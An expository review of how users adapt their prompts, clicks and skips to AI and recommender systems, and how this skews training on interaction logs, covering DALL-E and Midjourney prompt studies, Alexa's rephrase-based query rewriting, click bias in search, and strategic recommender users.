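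Training a generator on many such pairs gives it more examples of the adapted wording, which it already handled well. The pair doesn't show that the user wanted the same picture when she wrote "a dog on a beach". If the next version improves mainly on adapted prompts, users have even more reason to write them, and those prompts go into the following training set. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that training on such data would make a model more "model-like" in this sense.

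The argument is plausible, but they did not train a model to test it. The size of the effect would depend on how much ordinary wording remains in the data. Most threads contain only one or two prompts. Some users in these short threads will have liked the result of a plain request, but others will have already learnt from earlier threads which wording works best. Training on adapted prompts might also improve the response to plain ones, since a generator that learns to draw better dogs may do so however the user asks.

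The developer could make better use of the same log by pairing the user's first prompt with the image she finally liked, so that the generator learns to produce that picture from "a dog on a beach". But this works only if she changed the wording to suit the generator and not what she was asking for. If she had added a red ball to the scene, the same pairing would train the generator to include a ball when users ask only for a dog. Anyone who trains on such threads therefore has to separate adapted wording from added detail, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues could do only roughly.

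### Replaying prompts on another model

Logs from before and after an upgrade cannot show how much of an improvement comes from the model, because users change their prompts at the same time. Prompt replay separates the two by running prompts written for one model on another. The full design has four cells: old and new prompts, each on the old and the new model. Let Q(M, P) be the average quality when model M receives prompts P, with 1 for old and 2 for new. The total gain is then

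Q(M₂, P₂) − Q(M₁, P₁) = [Q(M₂, P₁) − Q(M₁, P₁)] + [Q(M₂, P₂) − Q(M₂, P₁)]

The *model effect* is the difference between the models on old prompts, and the *prompting effect* is the difference between new and old prompts on the new model.

Jahani and colleagues used this design in two experiments with 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts in total. They randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned $12 instead of $4.

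In the copying experiment, participants tried to reproduce a target image. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and measured their similarity to the target with CLIP, a neural network that produces similar vectors for similar images. In the other experiment, participants designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a Vermont brewery that required a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers calculated a quality score from the wins and losses. The table gives the gain of each combination of prompts and model over DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

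| | Image copying | Logo design |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) | −0.0125 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 | +0.8075 |
| Model effect, share of total gain | 51% | 92.7% |
| Prompting effect, share of total gain | 48% | 7.2% (not significant) |

Prompts thus account for about half of the gain in copying and little or none of it in logo design. Participants with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about a quarter longer in both experiments, but the extra words helped mainly in copying. Each accurate detail can bring a copy closer to its target, whereas a logo has no single correct version, so a short prompt may do as well as a long one.

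The 48% estimate has wide error margins (p = 0.024), and it is a share of a modest gain, since the upgrade improved copying by only 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for logos. Human raters disagreed so much about which logos were better that Jahani and colleagues relied on the language model's judgments, which may miss benefits that a client would care about.

A third group of participants used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before image generation. This hidden rewriting removed 58% of the upgrade's benefit in copying, apparently because it added details absent from the target. It made no significant difference to the logos. Automatic rewriting can spare users some adaptation, as Hao and colleagues intended, but it can also introduce a new flaw that users have to work around.

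### Why the Midjourney logs give a much larger share

Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, applied the same four-cell design to real Midjourney logs from before and after the upgrade from version 3 to version 4 in late 2022. Lin attributed 73% of the change in the images to prompts, 20% to the model and 7% to an interaction between them.

The two studies divide the total differently. Lin measures the effect of new prompts on the *old* model and counts whatever neither the new prompts nor the new model explains alone as the interaction. Jahani and colleagues measure the effect of new prompts on the *new* model, so their prompting effect includes the interaction. The table above has the figures needed to convert their results to Lin's method.

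| | Prompts alone | Model alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahani and colleagues, image copying | 12% | 51% | 37% |
| Jahani and colleagues, logo design | −2% | 93% | 9% |
| Lin, Midjourney logs | 73% | 20% | 7% |

The conversion widens the gap, so the accounting cannot explain it. A more likely explanation is that Lin measured how the images' content changed, whereas Jahani and colleagues scored quality. GPT-4o described each image, and another model turned the descriptions into vectors. Lin then calculated how far changing the prompt or model moved the result along the line from the old image's vector to the new one's.

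The old and new prompts also came from different projects. Lin took the final prompts of 1,000 sessions with each version and matched them by similarity, so that a prompt for a robot would be compared with another prompt for a robot. But one user may have wanted a rusty robot in a desert and the other a robot playing chess. Almost all of the difference between those images would come from the prompts, even if neither user had adapted to the model. By contrast, in the experiments by Jahani and colleagues, people with the same target or brief were all trying to make the same thing. Lin sometimes describes the 73% as a share of the improvement in output, but the method shows only that the new images are different, not that they are better.

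How long people use a model may also matter. Lin's 500 users had each submitted at least 50 prompts to each of four Midjourney versions, so they had months to learn what worked. Jahani and colleagues observed people for less than half an hour and may have missed slower adaptation. The effect of time can't be estimated from either study.

### Using a strength or avoiding a weakness

Lin's counts of individual words are more informative about compensation than the 73% figure. Lin compared each user's last 50 prompts before version 4's release with their first 50 afterwards. Words such as "realistic" and "detailed" became less common, because version 4 made realistic and detailed images by default. Colour terms and photographic terms such as "shutter speed" became more common, because version 4 handled them better. Users also wrote more full sentences instead of strings of keywords.

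Both changes are prompt adaptation, but they distort the apparent size of the upgrade in opposite directions. People added "realistic" to compensate for a weakness in version 3, which made that version look better than it would have with plain requests and the upgrade look smaller. When people began to name colours for version 4, they were using a new strength. This makes the upgrade look larger than a replay of old prompts would suggest, but the benefit is real, and the old model could not have provided it.

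Replaying prompts on the old model can help distinguish workarounds for its flaws from use of the new model's strengths. If users of the old model have learnt useful workarounds, their prompts should do better on it than prompts written for the new model. Jahani and colleagues found that, in both tasks, prompts from people who had practised on DALL-E 2 did no better on it than prompts from people who had practised on DALL-E 3. The prompting effect in the copying task therefore seems to come mostly from using DALL-E 3's ability to act on longer descriptions. Workarounds may still have played some part, since users had little time to discover them in ten attempts and the extra detail in the new prompts could have offset their absence. Either way, the 48% is not the share of DALL-E 3's performance that came from users compensating for its flaws.

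Lin argues that prompts in the Midjourney logs are also adapted more to the model's strengths than to its weaknesses, because in 96.5% of matched pairs the new prompt and the new model each moved the image towards the final result. This is weak evidence, since a prompt for a robot playing chess will make almost any model's image look more like a robot playing chess. The overall decomposition doesn't separate workarounds from newly useful words or changes of subject.

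To measure compensation for a weakness directly, a developer would need a third set of prompts, written by people who had not yet learnt how the model behaves. The developer would run these and the adapted prompts on the same model, and the difference in quality would show how much users' learning had improved the logged results. None of the three image studies did this. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), a benchmark for image generators, approximates natural prompts by using ChatGPT to remove style words from logged ones. Only some models respond to these words, which include "artstation", the name of an art website.

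### How far chatbot users adapt

Chatbot users seem to form prompting habits early and then change them little. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users, separating the task from the phrases around it, such as "please" or "can you". Users kept bringing new kinds of task, but within about five conversations they had settled on two to four ways of asking. These differed from one user to another, although one might expect them to converge if everyone were learning what suited the model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users have little reason to experiment because a poor prompt still gets a passable answer.

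Users may start adapting again when the model changes. When 246 of these users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first few requests differed from their last ones to the old model about as much as a beginner's requests differ from each other. They may have been learning how to prompt GPT-4 or giving it different tasks, since Zhu and colleagues also found that people phrase different kinds of task differently.

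However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat users with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat greatly over-represents heavy users. Individual Copilot users changed little over six months in 2024. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, because newcomers had different habits.

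Heavy Copilot users also completed more tasks from the beginning, which suggests that the same distortion can arise without adaptation. If people whose natural wording suits the model stay and others give up, a growing share of logged prompts will work even though nobody has learnt anything. Hicke and Tomlinson did not test this, and their measures are too coarse to detect a user swapping one keyword for a more effective one. Their completion label is also unreliable, since two human annotators agreed on it for only 62% of the conversations they checked.

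Trends in prompts over time are hard to interpret because new users keep arriving. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action explicitly to leaving the model to infer it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which includes a small qualitative comparison, instead found that later prompts were longer and more structured. Users may have dropped instructions that models no longer need and added detail that models can now use, but a change in who was writing the prompts could also explain either result.

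Not every difference between chatbot prompts and ordinary speech compensates for a model's flaws. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that people write 14.5% more politely and formally, and 5.3% more grammatically, to human agents than to AI assistants. Leaving out "please" saves effort without working around a flaw in the model. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that, within conversations, WildChat users adjusted their style to the model about as much as people adjust to each other.

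Running users' prompts on a different model could show whether their wording is tied to a particular chatbot, but the available example concerns a developer's prompt. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) ran a prompt optimised for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on another model, Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic adaptation clearly improved on the original prompt. Some automatically adapted prompts led to fewer errors on the basic test set, largely because the model declined to answer more often, and accuracy fell on a second set of questions. A prompt that transfers this well contains few adaptations to its first model's quirks, but a developer who tunes one prompt for a product may write quite differently from someone who has learnt by trial and error what to type into a chat window.

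## Voice assistants that learn from rephrased requests

A developer can also find the users' rewordings that succeed and automatically substitute them for the wordings that fail. Amazon began doing this with its voice assistant Alexa in 2019. According to Amazon Science's *Alexa enters the “age of self”*, the system relies on signs that Alexa mishandled a request, such as a customer interrupting the response and rephrasing the request. Amazon's engineers have published the method in detail. They later reported that the substitutions changed the logs the system learnt from, so that faulty requests began to look successful.

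### How Alexa learnt corrections from its customers

Alexa turns speech into text, and a language-understanding component then turns the text into an interpretation, which consists of a subject area, an intent and any names. It interprets "play despicable me", for example, as a music request to play the album "despicable me". Either step can go wrong, and customers sometimes misremember a title. Between the two steps, the correction system looks up the text in a table and, if it finds an entry, passes on a replacement, such as "play imagine dragons" for "play maj and dragons". Alexa doesn't ask the customer to confirm the change, because the engineers thought the question would itself be annoying.

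Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe how they filled this table from three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers:

1. They split each device's log into sessions wherever more than 45 seconds passed between requests.
2. They replaced each request with its interpretation, so that different wordings of the same request counted together.
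3. They added "success" or "failure" to the end of each session.
4. They counted how often each interpretation led to another interpretation, to success or to failure.

These counts define an absorbing Markov chain, in which a process moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches one it cannot leave. The ordinary states are interpretations, and the final states are success and failure. The table shows invented counts for 100 occurrences of each of three requests.

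| Request | Then "maj and dragons" | Then "imagine dragons" | Then "pop music" | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play maj and dragons" | 20 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| "Play imagine dragons" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| "Play pop music" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

Let s be the original request and t a possible replacement. The system gives t the score

score(s → t) = N(s, t) · P(success | t), where N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

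The matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving from one interpretation to another, and I is the identity matrix. N(s, t) is the average number of times a session starting with s passes through t. The score is therefore the probability that such a session ends in success with t as its last request.

In the example, Alexa hears "maj and dragons" again 20% of the time, so it occurs 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 times per session. "Imagine dragons" then occurs 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 times and scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. "Pop music" scores 0.10 and the original scores 0. "Imagine dragons" has the highest score, so the system adds "play imagine dragons" to the table. If the original had scored highest, the system would have left the request unchanged.

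Together, the scores give an apparent success rate of 55% for sessions that begin with a request Alexa never handled correctly. A log of final outcomes would show only that rate, but the chain uses the order of the requests to attribute success to the wording that worked.

### What counted as success

The engineers counted a session as a failure if the customer's last words were "stop" or something similar, or if the customer left after Alexa said it couldn't carry out the request. With few exceptions, they counted every other session as a success.

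Customers who give up after hearing "Sorry, I can't find the artist" therefore count correctly as failures. But if Alexa plays the wrong song and the customer lets it run or leaves the room, the session counts as a success. Suppose Alexa had answered "maj and dragons" with an obscure track, and that out of 100 customers, 40 said nothing more, 30 asked for Imagine Dragons again, 10 asked for pop music and 20 were misheard a second time. The original request would then score 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.50, against 0.34 for the correct replacement, so the system would keep the original. One customer's repair helps others only if successful repairs outnumber the sessions in which customers say nothing more. The formula for apparent success at the start assumed that a flaw the user notices but doesn't repair shows up as a failure, which is often untrue in Alexa's logs.

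Customers who settle for something else cause a different error. If 40 customers had switched to pop music and only 10 had repeated the band's name, "play pop music" would have scored 0.40 and "play imagine dragons" 0.11. Alexa would then have played pop music for everyone whose request it misheard in this way. The system made a similar error when it changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the newer album had been unavailable for part of the period, so customers had asked for the older one instead. The system also changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs". When customers try many specific alternatives, few use the same one, so a generic request that ends many sessions can get the highest score.

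### Results, and the comparison with no rewrite

In an A/B test that ran for over two weeks, the rewrites reduced the defect rate by more than 30%. Three months after launch, Ponnusamy and colleagues counted the distinct rewrites that made a statistically significant difference and found that 11.8 helped for every one that did harm. Before launch, annotators had judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites accurate and found almost the same ratio of helpful to harmful rewrites, 12.0.

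The annotations are better evidence than the defect rate. A machine-learning model identifies defects from the customer's words, Alexa's response and other signals from the exchange. It may miss a wrong song if the customer doesn't object, so a rewrite that replaces an error message with a plausible wrong answer could appear to reduce defects.

The engineers also tested whether each rewrite was better than no rewrite. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2021) explain in an extended version of the paper that this check ran every four hours and removed rewrites that led to significantly more defects than the original wording. For example, "play walk hard by dewey cox" had produced defects in six of eight cases and its rewrite, "play walk hard", in eight of 24, so the system kept the rewrite. Ponnusamy and colleagues call the improvement significant, although its one-sided p-value is 0.02 and their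 threshold is 0.01.

Samples this small are also rarely enough to show that a rewrite is harmful, so the engineers added a model that predicts defect rates from similar requests. It estimated that shortening "play happier by d. j. marshmello" to "play happier" would raise the defect rate from 30.9% to 60.5%, a large enough increase to remove the rewrite.

The engineers counted on this check to catch rewrites that were no longer needed. Once the newer Lil Wayne album became available, requests for it would start to succeed and the check would favour the original wording. But Amazon can only detect this change if some recent requests went through without the rewrite. Annotators judged about 6.4% of 921 randomly chosen rewrites to be bad, and the check removed only roughly one in eight of the bad ones. About a quarter of the rewrites it removed were good.

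### How a working correction erased its own evidence

*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) explains how a voice assistant can unlearn a correct fix. In the paper's example, Alexa mishears requests for the song "Team" by Lorde as "play theme". Customers rephrase, and the system learns to replace "play theme" with "play team by lorde", so they get the right song at once. But the training data leaves out the replacement and shows only "play theme" followed by success. As such sessions accumulate, the system learns to treat "play theme" as a request that works and stops replacing it. Customers then get the wrong music and start rephrasing again, and eventually the system restores the replacement.

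The invented counts for "maj and dragons" allow a rough estimate of the timing. Suppose the system retrains daily on the last 90 days of steady traffic, and that 90% of these requests succeed while the rewrite is live. Let f be the share of the 90 days during which the rewrite was live. The original's score is then proportional to 0.9f, and the replacement's to 0.4 × 0.9 × (1 − f). The original's score overtakes the replacement's when f exceeds 2/7, which takes 26 days. The rewrite then stays off for about 65 days, until the sessions it improved begin to drop out of the data, and the cycle starts again. Customers would have the correction less than a third of the time, although it worked throughout.

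Here, the faulty wording gets credit for the rewriting system's repair, much as the model in the invoice example got credit for the programmer's repair. Research on recommender systems had described feedback loops, but Ponnusamy and colleagues note that it had not considered misassigned credit.

The comparison with no rewrite doesn't solve this, because it can remove a harmful rewrite but can't restore a good one. Routine monitoring could also miss the problem. Amazon's figures still showed the 30% reduction in defects after 15 months, but they compared rewritten requests with requests that had no rewrite. If the system wrongly dropped a good rewrite, the requests it had applied to would no longer count as rewritten.

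The engineers give an example of the cycle but do not report how many rewrites went through it. They did measure a decline in the older method's ability to pick good rewrites as they retrained it on new feedback.

Always including the rewrite in the session, as if the customer had said it, causes the opposite error. Suppose "play la da dee" works well until a faulty rewrite changes it to "play lady". Customers now have to ask for "la da dee by cody simpson". In the data, "play la da dee" is always followed by "play lady" and then another attempt, so the original wording looks defective. The system gets no new evidence that the request would work without the rewrite, so it may take a long time to recover, or never recover.

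### Weighting each rewrite by its benefit

The solution of Ponnusamy and colleagues (2022) is to include a rewrite in the data to the extent that it helps. Suppose a customer makes request i, the system changes it to k, and the customer then makes request j. The method divides the credit among three links:

| Link | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| i → k | α | Estimated probability that the rewrite works better than no rewrite |
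| k → j | β = α^ρ | Falls as j becomes more similar to the rewrite |
| i → j | γ = 1 − αβ | Leaves the rewrite out |

The method estimates α by comparing how often the same request succeeds with and without the rewrite, allowing for the uncertainty in both rates. It uses the customer's own history if there is enough of it, then falls back on data from all customers, and finally on data about similar kinds of changes. The similarity ρ ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on spelling and sound. A customer who follows "play lady" with a request that sounds much like it probably didn't get the right song.

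With α = 0.9 and an unrelated next request (ρ = 0), β is 1 and γ is 0.1, so the rewrite counts almost fully. With α = 0.2 and a similar next request (ρ = 0.8), β is about 0.28 and γ about 0.94, so the rewrite counts for little.

On annotated requests, the new method scored 27.45% higher than the old one on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a method ranks good rewrites above bad ones. It also improved as the engineers retrained it, while the old method got worse. The engineers then ran A/B tests in six languages for nearly six weeks. The new method produced fewer defects than the old one, with reductions ranging from 22.73% in German to 31.22% in French.

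The deployed version also condensed conversations with clarifying questions into single requests, which may account for some of the reduction in defects. The 27.45% figure reflects only the new weighting, because both methods in that comparison condensed conversations this way.

The weights still depend on a model's judgement of which interactions went well, so they reflect its mistakes. They are also unreliable for rare or highly personal requests. If a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, its long record of success keeps it in use until many customers have had a bad experience. The engineers relied on separate, more frequent checks to limit this, and suggested giving recent data more weight.

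### Better ways to recognise a rephrased request

The Markov chain counts how often one request follows another, whether or not they mean the same thing, so it can count a request the user settled for as a correction. In *Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to read a whole session, including Alexa's responses and the time between requests, and pick out the request that rephrases an earlier one. They tested it on 5,463 sessions in which human annotators had found a rephrasing that the Markov chain had missed. It identified the right request in 67–72% of them, compared with 40–45% for the best method that looked only at pairs of requests. But the training labels came from the Markov chain's most confident decisions, so the new model may have learnt some of the chain's mistakes.

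Even a correctly identified rephrasing doesn't show what went wrong. Tulsiani, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems*, found reformulations in about 15% of the interactions they analysed. Two speech-recognition models had word error rates 11% and 15% higher on requests that customers then repeated or rephrased than on a random sample. If these are relative increases, as is usual in the field, recognition errors can explain only some of the rephrasing. Because the cause can be unclear, *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) looks for repeated defects that the language-understanding component could plausibly fix by itself.

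Training every component of an assistant on the same negative feedback can make the assistant less accurate. *Feedback Attribution for Counterfactual Bandit Learning in Multi-Domain Spoken Language Understanding* (Falke and Lehnen, 2021) simulated an assistant in which separate models identify the subject area, the intent and the details of a request. The feedback was positive only if all three were right. On one dataset, the models initially interpreted 57.9% of requests entirely correctly. Training all of them on the overall feedback lowered this to 49.6%, because models that had been right received the same penalty as the one that had been wrong. Training only on the positive feedback raised it to 78.1%. That result depends on reliable positive feedback, which the simulation provided but logs containing masked failures do not.

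### What carries over to language models

Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+, routes requests among several large models, so the published papers describe an earlier Alexa. But misplaced credit can arise wherever software changes a request before the model receives it and the log keeps only the user's words, as with the version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrites prompts. A developer who sees short prompts followed by good pictures might conclude that the image generator no longer needs the rewriting. Logging both versions of each prompt and leaving a random share of prompts unaltered would show how much the rewriting contributes.

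Alexa's counting method transfers less well to chatbots. Alexa customers make short requests, and the same mistakes recur across many households, so about a million interpretations were enough for the chain. Chatbot requests are longer and more varied, and a reworded request often adds a new preference. A 45-second limit would also split many chats in the wrong place, because people need time to read a long answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead prompted a language model to find rephrasing in chatbot logs. Such feedback may not help in training, and Liu and colleagues report mixed results.

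Credit also works differently when developers train the model itself. If a language model learns to handle a wording that used to fail, it is correct to credit the model with later successes on that wording. The cycle could return, though, if a developer trained each new version from the same base model using only recent logs. Users would make few complaints about a version that had learnt the correction, so the next training set would lack the examples that version had learnt from. Keeping earlier corrections in the training data would guard against this.

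## Clicks, skips and strategic users in search and recommendation

Developers of search engines and recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or products a person is offered next, learned from implicit feedback long before chatbots became popular. Users of these systems also compensate for flaws by reading further down a poor list of results, rewording a query, or skipping a song they enjoy so that the system won't play many more like it.

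### Why a click is a biased sign of relevance

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested the obvious interpretation of a click, that the user found the result relevant. They tracked students' eye movements as the students used Google to answer ten questions. In the first round, students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more (29 students produced usable recordings). Google might simply have put the better result first, so in a second round (16 usable recordings) the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked.

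Across the original and swapped rankings combined, students who clicked on only one of the top two results chose the first 34 times and the second twice when the judges preferred the first. When the judges preferred the second, students still chose the first 15 times and the second nine times. This is position bias, meaning that a result's place in the list affects its chance of a click, whatever its relevance. One cause is that people often don't look at the lower results. Another, which Joachims and colleagues call trust bias, is that people rely on the search engine's ranking even for results they have looked at.

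Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results. Students given a reversed list read more of it, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. Reading further compensated for much of the poor ranking. Clicks per query fell only from 0.80 to 0.64, so that measure would have made the reversed ranking look only a fifth worse. The students also clicked on less promising results. Only five students saw the reversed lists, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

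Joachims and colleagues found that clicks were more reliable when treated as comparisons between results. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. These inferred preferences agreed with a judge's 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed 89.5% of the time. The method worked about as well when Google's results were shown in reverse order. Another rule assumed that a clicked result was better than an unclicked one just below it. This rule was right 84.1% of the time on normal rankings, but it would have scored 62.4% even if users had always clicked on the first result. Much of its apparent accuracy came from repeating Google's ranking, and it fell to 70% on reversed lists.

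### Rephrased queries and good abandonment

A user's next search can show that a click disappointed them. In *Beyond Clicks* (2013), Hassan, Shi and colleagues at Microsoft describe someone who searched for "greenfield, mn accident", opened a page and stayed for 36 seconds. Researchers often treat a visit of at least 30 seconds as a sign of satisfaction. But the page was about an accident in 2010, and the user soon searched again, adding details about an accident from the previous day.

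To test such signals, the researchers had annotators review about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries and judge whether the first query had satisfied the user.

| What counts as satisfaction | Correct predictions | Unsatisfactory queries detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any click | 38.9% | 21.5% |
| A click followed by at least 30 seconds on the page | 56.1% | 60.3% |
| No rephrased query afterwards | 79.2% | 68.4% |
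| A model that uses both clicks and the next query | 84.2% | 86.0% |

The percentages imply that about 60% of the queries in the sample were unsatisfactory, so always predicting dissatisfaction would have beaten both click rules. The researchers balanced the sample and included only queries followed by another query, so it doesn't represent ordinary traffic. The annotators could also see the next query, which may make rephrasing look more informative than it is. Even so, rephrasing alone missed nearly a third of the unsatisfactory queries, because some dissatisfied users move on to something else.

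Hassan and colleagues also analysed search tasks that users had rated themselves. Of 7,459 tasks with up to five queries, users were satisfied with 86%, but only 61% were both satisfactory and complete after a single query. If every additional query were a repair, the first-attempt success rate would be 61%, although 86% of tasks appeared successful. However, in successful tasks, people often searched using a term they had just learnt from a page, which is a normal way to explore a subject. In unsuccessful tasks, queries were more alike and closer together, at 73 seconds apart on average compared with 91 in successful tasks. The first-attempt success rate is therefore probably higher than 61%, leaving aside cases where users believed a wrong answer.

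Leaving without a click is also ambiguous. Someone who searches for the weather in New York may read the forecast on the results page and close it. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, call this good abandonment because the results page itself meets the user's need. They sampled 3,600 Google queries from the United States, Japan and China that had no click or further query within 24 hours. They judged from the wording alone that an ideal results page could have answered 32–55% of the abandoned queries from phones, depending on the country, and 19–32% of those from computers.

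The researchers then checked the results pages and found that, on average, these clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. They did not ask any users, so they could not tell who had left satisfied. The same uncertainty affects the "walkaways" in chatbot logs. But treating every abandoned search as a failure would clearly be wrong, and training a search engine to maximise clicks would penalise it for showing answers, such as a weather forecast, on the results page itself.

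### Users who manage their recommendations

Recommender systems use people's past behaviour to choose what to show them, and many users know this. They may therefore click or skip partly to influence future recommendations, a behaviour researchers call strategization. Users who do this are compensating for a flaw in the system when, for example, they ignore a song they like because the system overreacts to a single play.

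Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They analysed how 657 people behaved over two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither. The player chose every song at random in both sessions, so differences between the groups had to come from what people had been led to expect.

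Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for about a fifth less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give the system more information. People who were told that the algorithm gave more weight to likes and dislikes gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among those told that it gave more weight to listening time. These descriptions had no significant effect on listening time itself.

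Participants might have been following hints in the instructions. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes than the uninformed group, although their instructions did not mention likes. The promise of recommendations also made people use other controls more, such as pause and rewind, which no instructions mentioned. However, the descriptions had a similar effect on people who expected no recommendations and so had little reason to influence the algorithm. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategic behaviour than the effect of the descriptions.

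In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants reported strategic behaviour on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked, used private browsing, or kept separate accounts for different moods. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) had predicted that strategic behaviour by users would be relatively limited. The experiment doesn't establish how common such behaviour is, because the instructions drew people's attention to the algorithm and each person used the player only briefly. But the promise of recommendations had a larger effect on people who often used music services (4.7 extra likes and dislikes) than on those who rarely did (1.5), which is consistent with frequent users learning such habits on real platforms or caring more about the result.

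### What a system learns from strategic users

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% of whom said they tried to influence their feed. One respondent watched videos in the "correct" category to the end even when they were uninteresting. In the paper's mathematical model, people with minority tastes have a particular reason to hide what they like.

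In the researchers' example, most viewers like football and comedy, while a minority like chess and comedy. The system shows each new user some of everything, then settles on football or chess. If a chess fan happens to watch some comedy but no chess during this trial period, the system classifies her as a football fan. In a numerical version of the example, watching comedy gives her 0.30 units of enjoyment now but creates a 19% chance of this mistake. The right recommendations are worth 1.8 units to her later, so the expected loss is about 0.35 units. She is better off skipping all comedy, even though she would enjoy nine out of ten comedy videos.

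If the system treats her behaviour as her real taste, it will predict that chess fans dislike comedy. Haupt and colleagues point out that strategic users can make their whole group look more stereotypical than it is. In their two-group model, each member would be at least as well off if the others in the group watched what they liked.

The mistake may do little harm while the algorithm stays the same. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows that strategic behaviour can even help a platform whose interests are close enough to the user's, because it provides information the system would otherwise miss. For example, the chess fan's refusal to watch comedy helps the system give her chess.

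The data become misleading when the platform changes its algorithm. Suppose a new version can mix several interests in one feed. The chess fan no longer has a reason to avoid comedy and would watch 90% of the comedy videos she saw, but a prediction based on the old logs is that she would watch none. If the developers rely on those logs, the new system won't show her any comedy, so it won't collect the data that would correct the error. More data from the old algorithm would only make the developers more confident in the wrong prediction. These clicks and skips partly reflect the system people were using at the time, as do prompts that users have adapted to one version of Midjourney.

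Developers could switch to a signal that users don't yet manipulate, such as how long they pause on a post, but users may learn about that too. Cen and colleagues (2023) instead recommend giving people less reason to behave strategically, for instance by offering a choice of algorithms and ways to give feedback. Haupt and colleagues suggest an automatic private mode, in which the platform promises that watching popular content won't affect recommendations. The chess fan could then watch comedy safely, but the system would have less information about her.

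Haupt and colleagues also argue that platforms can take explicit feedback at face value, because users don't have to give up an enjoyable video to press a button. In the music experiment, though, the number of likes and dislikes was 1.8 times as high under one description of the algorithm as under another, so a change in that number doesn't necessarily reflect a change in how much people enjoy the songs.

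### Engagement that users regret

Strategic users hold back from things they enjoy, but people also keep watching things they would rather stop watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two decision-making systems, an impulsive one that reacts to the current item and a reflective one that evaluates whether the visit is worth the time.

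Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective system, and let 1 be the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the user still wants more with probability c, so the average number of items they want is 1/(1 − c). Once they have had enough, impulse carries them on to another item with probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. This adds m/(1 − m) items on average, each of which wastes one unit of time. The expected length of a visit and its net benefit are therefore

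Length = 1/(1 − c) + m/(1 − m)

Benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − c) − m/(1 − m)

With v at 1.3, changes to the content could have these effects:

| | c | m | Length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| Content that interests the user for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |

The last two rows have the same visit length, but the user gains nothing in one and 3.9 units in the other. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, visits get longer until m passes 0.75. Then the reflective system foresees that a visit will do more harm than good, and the user stops coming.

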